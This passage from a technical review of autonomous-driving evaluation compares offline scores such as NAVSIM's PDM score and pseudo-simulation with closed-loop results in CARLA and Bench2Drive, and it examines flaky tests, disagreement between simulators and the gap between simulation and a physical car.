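The first stage works much like NAVSIM, except that other vehicles adjust their speed to the car by a simple rule. For the second stage, the group uses Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs the recorded scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. The group renders views in advance from around the place the human driver had reached after four seconds. These viewpoints lie up to 2 m to either side, in steps of 0.5 m, and every 5 m along the stretch of road the car could have reached. The network plans another four seconds from each view.

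The views do not count equally. Let x̂ be the place where the car ended the first stage and xᵢ the position of view i. The weight of that view, before scaling so that all weights add up to 1, is

wᵢ = exp(−‖xᵢ − x̂‖² / (2σ²)), with σ² = 0.1

The second-stage score s₂ is the weighted average over the views, and the final score is s₁ × s₂, where s₁ is the first-stage score. If distances are in metres, a view half a metre from the car's endpoint has 29% of the weight of a view at the endpoint, and a view one metre away has less than 1%. The weighting keeps improbable positions from affecting the score, but it also means that a network whose first plan ends near the human's position is hardly tested on recovering from 2 m away.

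Displaced views can reveal faults that a short rollout from the lane centre would miss. For example, one network in the car model steers 0.25° further away from the centre for every metre of displacement. At 30 km/h, a 1 cm displacement grows to only 2 cm in four seconds and 7 cm in eight, but a car that starts 50 cm off centre is about 1 m off after four seconds.

Cao and colleagues compared their score with scores from eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan for 83 planners. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage rollout. Squaring these correlations shows that their score accounts for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores and the single-stage score for about 70%. Average distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

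These planners again received the positions of road users, not images, so the rendered views did not affect the 0.89. The group tested the images separately with a camera-only version of TransFuser trained on real images. It scored 62.3 on real views, 61.0 on rendered views from the same positions and 44.2 on rendered views from displaced positions. It identified roads and vehicles almost equally well in both rendered sets, which suggests that the displacement itself caused most of the drop to 44.2. These results support using the rendered images but do not show that the score predicts how camera-based planners drive.

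Pseudo-simulation takes considerably less computation than closed-loop simulation. An eight-second closed-loop drive at ten plans per second needs 80 runs of the planner, while the paper reports 13 runs per scene for pseudo-simulation, about six times fewer. However, the correlation test used 4,164 displaced views for 244 scenes, or about 18 runs per scene including the first stage, which is about 4.4 times fewer than the closed-loop drive. With a quarter of the views, the correlation stayed above 0.85. The runs can also be done in parallel because all the images already exist.

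Preparing the images takes one to two hours of computing per scene, or 450–900 hours for the 450 scenes in the group's public benchmark. This preparation is done only once, so the method is worthwhile mainly when many networks are tested on the same scenes.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

The nuPlan comparisons used similar scoring rules offline and in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues tried a harder comparison, pairing PDM scores on NAVSIM's real recordings with driving scores on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. They found published results on both benchmarks for eight planners.

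| Planner | PDM score | No collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

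The rank correlation between PDM score and driving score was 0.90. Among the parts of the PDM score, progress was the best predictor of driving score at 0.83, followed by staying on the road at 0.71 and time to collision at 0.59. Avoiding collisions was the weakest at 0.45.

All the planners except SafeDrive have NC scores between 97.8 and 98.6. These seven scores are too close to rank the planners well, so the low correlation for collisions does not mean that collisions matter little. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises to 0.67 for collisions and 0.89 for progress.

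Trajectory error tracks driving score far less closely. In the same paper's table of seven planners, its rank correlation with driving score was −0.14, whereas a useful error measure would have a value close to −1. Those seven driving scores come from stricter benchmark rules than the eight scores here. Under the same rules as the eight, the correlation is 0.04.

Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both sets. The PDM score ranks these three correctly, while trajectory error ranks them in reverse order.

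The sample has only eight planners, and Wang and colleagues assembled it from tables in other papers. The correlation of 0.90 has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.98, and the interval for the collision correlation includes zero. The planners also differ in their sensors, training data and network size. A stronger image-processing network could raise both scores, so the correlation may partly reflect general improvements in the field.

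A planner's two scores come from separately trained networks. SafeDrive used three cameras and planned four seconds ahead for NAVSIM, but was trained separately for Bench2Drive with four cameras and a three-second plan. The 0.90 therefore shows that methods that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, but a team deciding whether to approve one finished network needs to know more than that. It is also little help in choosing between candidates with close NAVSIM scores. SparseDriveV2 and SafeDrive are 0.4 points apart on NAVSIM and 22 points apart in Bench2Drive driving score.

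### The trade-off between safety and progress

SafeDrive ranks third by PDM score but fifth by driving score. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, designed it to estimate the risk of hitting each nearby road user at each moment of a planned path, and it has the best safety scores of the eight. Wang and colleagues argue that its excessive caution raises its NAVSIM score but leads to slow-driving penalties and timeouts in the closed loop.

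The published figures give this explanation little support. SafeDrive's progress is the third highest of the eight. It beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on progress, collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but both have higher driving scores, so no reweighting of these four parts could rank the three planners in the order of their driving scores. Wang and colleagues state that the driving scores in this comparison come from a protocol that reports slow driving separately. Kim and colleagues list a penalty for low speed among the scoring rules, but they give no figures for how fast SafeDrive drove. Slow driving remains a possible cause, but nobody has measured it.

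Slow driving can change a ranking. *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same planners under two sets of scoring rules. The stricter set includes slow driving in the driving score and allows less time, while the other treats speed as a separate "efficiency" figure.

| Planner | Efficiency | Driving score, speed separate | Driving score, slow driving penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
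| Hydra-NeXt | 198 | 73.9 | 65.9 |
| Hydra-MDP | 187 | 60.0 | 52.8 |
| UniAD | 129 | 45.8 | 37.7 |
| DriveAdapter | 70 | 64.2 | 42.9 |
| ThinkTwice | 69 | 62.4 | 39.9 |

The two slowest planners lose more than 20 points under the stricter rules, while the other three lose about eight. DriveAdapter scores higher than Hydra-MDP under one set of rules and ten points lower under the other. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) separately describes pitfalls in Bench2Drive's protocol.

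When the rules do not penalise slow driving, driving faster can lower the driving score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner that rates several target speeds for safety and picks one of those rated safe. Picking the fastest of these instead of the middle one raised efficiency from 176 to 253, but lowered the driving score from 74.3 to 69.5 and the success rate from 49.1% to 40.5%. Both results come from the same network, so they are better evidence of a trade-off than any comparison between different planners. They also show why no fixed weight for progress in an offline score can suit every closed-loop test.

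The offline scores seem to reward caution. On the leaderboard that Cao and colleagues published in March 2026, the four best learned planners scored 67–80% on first-stage progress, while three weaker ones, RAP, NavFormer and the camera-only TransFuser, scored about 84%. The better planners still scored higher overall because they avoided collisions and stayed on the road more often.

Some planners, including SafeDrive and Hydra-MDP, also learn to predict parts of the PDM score for many candidate paths and use these predictions to choose one. This can improve driving, but it makes the score a less independent test, as DiffusionDriveV2 showed when it improved on NAVSIM but got worse in closed-loop simulation.

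### Why the same score did worse on longer routes

Aich and colleagues also calculated the PDM score for their 82 TransFuser variants in CARLA. The score tracked driving performance less closely there than in nuPlan, and less closely than their uncertainty-weighted error did. They suggest that the PDM score relies too heavily on assumptions about how other vehicles react and what is known of the surroundings.

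Route length is another likely reason. Their routes averaged 1.5 km, whereas Bench2Drive's are about 150 m long, according to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026). At 30 km/h without stops, the longer routes take three minutes and the shorter ones 18 seconds. A four-second rollout lasts 22% as long as the shorter drive but only 2% as long as the longer one. Dauner and colleagues found that agreement rose as closed-loop drives got shorter, which is consistent with this explanation.

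The sets of planners differ too. Wang and colleagues compared eight designs whose driving scores ranged from 46 to 89, and designs that far apart are easier to rank. Aich and colleagues compared variants of one design, although they widened the range by switching off parts of some networks. They also ran the offline and closed-loop tests on the same trained networks, so their study tests more directly whether the score predicts how a particular network will drive. No study has changed these conditions one at a time, so the effect of each is unknown.

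### Failures that short rollouts cannot show

Replayed traffic does not respond to the car, so a plan's score can be too high or too low. Suppose a network plans to pull into a narrow gap in front of a van. The van's driver had no reason to brake in the recording, so the replayed van hits the car from behind. NAVSIM does not count this as the car's fault, and the plan may score well. Another network might plan to merge where a real driver would slow slightly to let the car in. The replayed driver doesn't slow down, so a reasonable plan ends in a collision.

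Dauner and colleagues found that replacing the replayed traffic in the closed-loop test with reactive vehicles had little effect on the correlation. But those vehicles only followed the centre of their lane and adjusted their speed by a simple rule. Cao and colleagues used the same kind of vehicles in their rollouts, and their pedestrians still followed the recorded paths. Neither experiment included drivers who swerve, hesitate or refuse to give way.

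Pseudo-simulation also misses slow drift, except where displaced views happen to expose it. It covers eight seconds in total and lets the network plan only twice, so a network whose plans jump back and forth from one moment to the next could produce two sensible plans and still drive badly. Small delays can also build up. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a slightly slow car loses about 2% in NAVSIM, but on a real route it might miss a green light, wait through the whole red phase and run out of time. This could plausibly explain why progress predicted driving well, but they did not test it.

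Finally, NAVSIM and CARLA differ in how a planned path becomes the car's movement. NAVSIM uses the same controller and simple car model for every planner, while in CARLA the developers must convert the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The planner TCP can produce both a path and direct commands. In Li and colleagues' results, its driving score was 59.9 when it followed the path and 30.5 when it used the commands. NAVSIM scores only paths, so it could not have been used to predict the lower score.

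Improvements can go unnoticed in the same way. Li and colleagues built Hydra-NeXt by adding direct control outputs to Hydra-MDP, along with a step that favours movements the car can physically make. Under the stricter rules, the driving score rose from 52.8 to 65.9. The PDM score rose from 86.5 to 88.6, and that gain came only from improvements in the planned paths, because NAVSIM never used the new control outputs.

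## How far closed-loop simulation can itself be trusted

Comparisons between offline and closed-loop tests treat the closed-loop result as correct, and that result usually comes from a simulator. But a simulated drive can end differently when repeated, run in another simulator or tried with a physical car. Some of the apparent errors of offline tests may therefore be errors of the simulation.

### Repeating the same drive

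A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing in it has changed. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured flakiness in the simulators CARLA and BeamNG. They ran each test ten times, after fixing the random seeds and other settings they could control. They used 1,000 random tests for each setup except TransFuser, which had 100 because it was slow to simulate. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed at least once.

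| Setup | Lane keeping | Distance to vehicles | Distance to static objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, small town with traffic | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1% | – | – | – |

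The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so a simple scene seems to make verdicts much more repeatable, which helps lane-keeping studies on empty roads.

Two of the BeamNG figures for tests that changed verdict are probably too high, those for distance to vehicles and for static objects. The paper also reports that 744 of 1,000 tests failed on distance to vehicles at least once in ten runs, and that 712 of 1,000 failed when each test ran only once. If the two batches were alike, most of the 744 must fail nearly every time. At least 420 or so should have failed all ten runs, so at most about 32% of the 1,000 tests changed verdict. The same reasoning lowers the figure for static objects to about 3%.

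A low percentage of tests that change verdict between runs can also mislead, because those tests may account for almost all the failures. With Pylot, 66 of 1,000 tests failed on distance to vehicles at least once in ten runs, and 64 of those 66 also passed at least once. Running each test once revealed only 19 of the 66.

Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests to see whether the odd runs were glitches they could discard. Only one test broke the laws of physics: the street disappeared. In 11, a vehicle became unstable, for example by suddenly spinning. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs but not in others.

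Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, a later version of TransFuser. In 40 of them (31%), the number of infractions varied between runs. The verdict may not have changed in all 40, because a drive with one collision and a drive with two both fail. In one scenario, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but a software bug made CARLA count between zero and five collisions. The differences were more serious in another scenario, where the car sometimes got through a four-way stop safely, sometimes hit another car and sometimes ended up in a deadlock.

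The same study repeated 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, and found no variation between runs, even in the vehicles' paths. However, those tests used a different driving program, which received distance measurements instead of camera images. Perfectly repeatable results can also be wrong, since a simulator can make the same error every time.

Osikowicz and colleagues suggest several causes of the variation in CARLA, including tasks that run in an unpredictable order and tiny rounding differences that grow as vehicles react to each other. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) still describes significant random variation in commonly used simulators.

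### How random verdicts lower a correlation

Suppose an offline test classifies 100 drives perfectly, failing the 10 that are unsafe and passing the other 90. Suppose also that the simulator misclassifies one drive in ten, at random.

| | Simulator records a safe drive | Simulator records an unsafe drive |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline pass** | 81 | 9 |
| **Offline failure** | 1 | 9 |

The correlation between the two tests is now 0.62 instead of 1. Half of the 18 recorded failures look like failures the offline test missed, although it made no mistakes.

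The damage is smaller when safe and unsafe drives are equally common. If the simulator is wrong at a rate e, then

measured correlation = true correlation × (1 − 2e)

When the error rate e is 10%, a perfect test has a measured correlation of 0.8. Running each drive three times and taking the majority result lowers the error rate to 2.8% and raises the correlation to 0.94. Averaging over many routes also helps, and the studies that ranked networks by driving score did this.

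The share of tests that change verdict in ten runs gives only a range for e, the share of single runs that depart from their test's usual verdict. With Pylot, 6% of tests change verdict, so e is between 0.6%, if every test is slightly flaky, and 3%, if a few tests are as unpredictable as a coin toss. The correlation hardly falls at either value. For lane keeping in BeamNG's small town, e is between about 10% and 33%, enough to reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to between 0.7 and 0.3.

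Random errors in the simulation's verdicts probably explain few of the failures that offline testing missed in the PreScan study of steering networks. If 10% of the verdicts had been wrong, at least seven or eight of the 76 offline failures should have been recorded as safe drives, but only two were. This argument would fail only if the wrong verdicts were concentrated among drives that had passed offline.

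Repeating a simulation averages out only random errors. If a simulator's tyres always grip too well, every repeat has the same fault. A fault shared by the offline and closed-loop tests can even raise the correlation between their results, for example if unrealistic images cause a network to make the same mistakes in both.

### The same test in two simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, tested one pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. In every scenario, a car drove along a straight street while a pedestrian crossed from the right. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find dangerous cases. It found 400 in each simulator, all collisions or near misses. A case counted as a safety violation if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

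The group then ran each simulator's cases in the other one. The table shows what happened to the violations.

| Violations found in | Run again in | Still violations | Pedestrian now detected | No longer a collision or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan (229) | Pro-SiVIC | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| Pro-SiVIC (236) | PreScan | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

Another 38 PreScan cases became violations only in Pro-SiVIC. The verdict changed for 189 of the 400 PreScan cases (47%), compared with 24 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC cases (6%). PreScan may have been the stricter simulator for this system, in which case a scenario dangerous enough to cause a violation in Pro-SiVIC would usually cause one in PreScan too.

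The detection system only warned the driver and never braked, so its outputs could not affect how close the car came to the pedestrian. The 106 cases that stopped being dangerous must therefore come from differences in how the simulators move cars and people or measure the encounter. When a network steers, such differences also change the images it receives, so the drives could diverge further.

Borg and colleagues found only one condition that predicted violations in both simulators, a car speed of at least 72 km/h. A developer using just one simulator would have found several more such conditions and might have tried to fix faults that the system did not have.

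These rates don't apply to ordinary driving, because the search looked for dangerous cases. It also ran in one simulator, so it may have picked out cases that depended on that simulator's peculiarities.

### Requiring simulators to agree

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presents MultiSim, a method that searches for failures that do not depend on one simulator. MultiSim generates roads, runs the network on each road in two simulators, and favours roads where the car strays far from the lane centre by similar amounts in both. The researchers tested three lane-keeping networks (DAVE-2, the transformer ViT and the planner TCP) with pairs drawn from the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. A drive failed if the car strayed more than 2.2 m from the lane centre.

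The group checked a sample of the failures by running each one five times in every simulator that the search had not used. A failure counted as confirmed only if it happened every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were confirmed, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An older method, which searches in two simulators separately and then exchanges the results, reached 65%.

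Part of MultiSim's advantage is automatic, because its failures had already occurred in two simulators and needed to recur in only one more to be confirmed. For DAVE-2, the best single-simulator search found about as many confirmed failures in the same time as the best MultiSim pair, and MultiSim's main gain was that fewer of its reported failures were unconfirmed.

The results also depended on the pair of simulators. Of the failures found with BeamNG and Donkey, Udacity confirmed 99% for DAVE-2 but only 26% for TCP. Of those found with BeamNG and Udacity, Donkey confirmed 55% for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP. The 99% may be due more to Udacity than to DAVE-2. The group noticed that Udacity's car could not steer as sharply as the others, and a car that easily leaves the road will also fail in most tests that caused failures in other simulators.

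Using two simulators can slow the search for failures and complicate the setup. MultiSim took 35–56% of its search time to find its first confirmed failure for DAVE-2, compared with 22–26% for single-simulator searches. For TCP, however, MultiSim was faster on average. The group also had to use two computers for one pair of simulators because BeamNG did not support Linux and Udacity did not run on their Windows machine.

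Voting among simulators can also hide real failures. Suppose each simulator catches 80% of real failures and wrongly fails 10% of safe drives, and their mistakes are independent.

| A drive fails if | Real failures caught | Safe drives wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails it | 80% | 10% |
| Both of two simulators fail it | 64% | 1% |
| Either of two simulators fails it | 96% | 19% |
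| At least two of three simulators fail it | 90% | 3% |

Counting a failure only when it occurs in two simulators suits a developer who wants to find bugs worth fixing, but a team deciding whether to approve a network has more reason to investigate a failure in either one. Simulators' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. If none of them models water on the windscreen, they can all produce the same wrong result.

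### From the simulator to a physical car

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco and colleagues compared laps by a simulated car with laps by a physical model car on a matching track. They altered the camera images in the same way for both cars and gave each lap a severity score, based on whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early this happened. The two cars had the same score in 58% of 285 pairs of laps, while the physical car did worse in 27% and the simulated car did worse in 15%.

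The errors matter most when a network passes in simulation but fails on the physical car. The group examined 86 cases in which the simulated car finished its lap without leaving the track. The physical car left the track in 25 of them (29%).

The simulator overestimated the harm from deliberate attacks. The group added a pattern to the images, calculated to push the network's steering to one side. The attack did more harm in simulation in 16 of 36 pairs, and more harm on the physical track in none. They suggest that noise in real images weakens such patterns.

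Some of these differences may come from training or chance rather than the simulator, because the group trained separate copies of each network for the simulator and the physical car and drove one lap per setting. A small indoor track also leaves out most of what a full-size car meets, such as real raindrops, which made the network in the Munich car fail although artificial ones had not.

### Thresholds and near misses

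A pass/fail verdict is most likely to change between runs when the car's maximum cross-track error is usually close to the limit. Suppose that error has a standard deviation of 10 cm across runs, and the limit is 1 m. A car that typically reaches 0.95 m fails 31% of the time, while one that typically reaches 0.60 m almost never fails. If the limit were 0.60 m, the second car would fail about half the time.

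The choice of limit therefore affects how flaky a set of tests appears. In *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share of flaky tests ranged from 1% to 5% depending on the definition of a failed test. The choice of roads has a similar effect. Sorokin and colleagues trained a program to predict where simulators would disagree, and it predicted disagreement on roads between those that passed and those that failed. A set of tests with many such borderline roads will produce more disagreement than ordinary driving would.

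Recording the measured distance as well as the pass/fail verdict preserves information about near misses. For example, two networks might typically reach 0.3 m and 0.9 m from the lane centre, with the same 10 cm variation and a 1 m limit. The second would fail about one drive in six, but would have an 18% chance of passing ten drives in a row. If it did, the two networks' verdicts would be identical, but the distances would show the difference from the first drive onward.

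Some near-miss measures vary less between simulators than others. Borg and colleagues counted a near miss if the car came within 1 m of the pedestrian or within 0.5 seconds of a collision. When they ran Pro-SiVIC's cases in PreScan, the shortest time to collision changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49% of them. That time came from a simulated sensor and was set to four seconds if the sensor never detected the pedestrian. The pedestrian's distance from the system's warning area changed less, by no more than 1 m in 87% of cases. Borg and colleagues therefore recommend measures that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models.

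A near miss in simulation also does not necessarily predict a failure on the road. Stocco and colleagues tried to use the simulated laps that had passed to choose which settings to test on the physical car. Cross-track error did not help, but the network's uncertainty, measured with dropout, worked better. Testing only the settings with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 physical failures with about half the laps.
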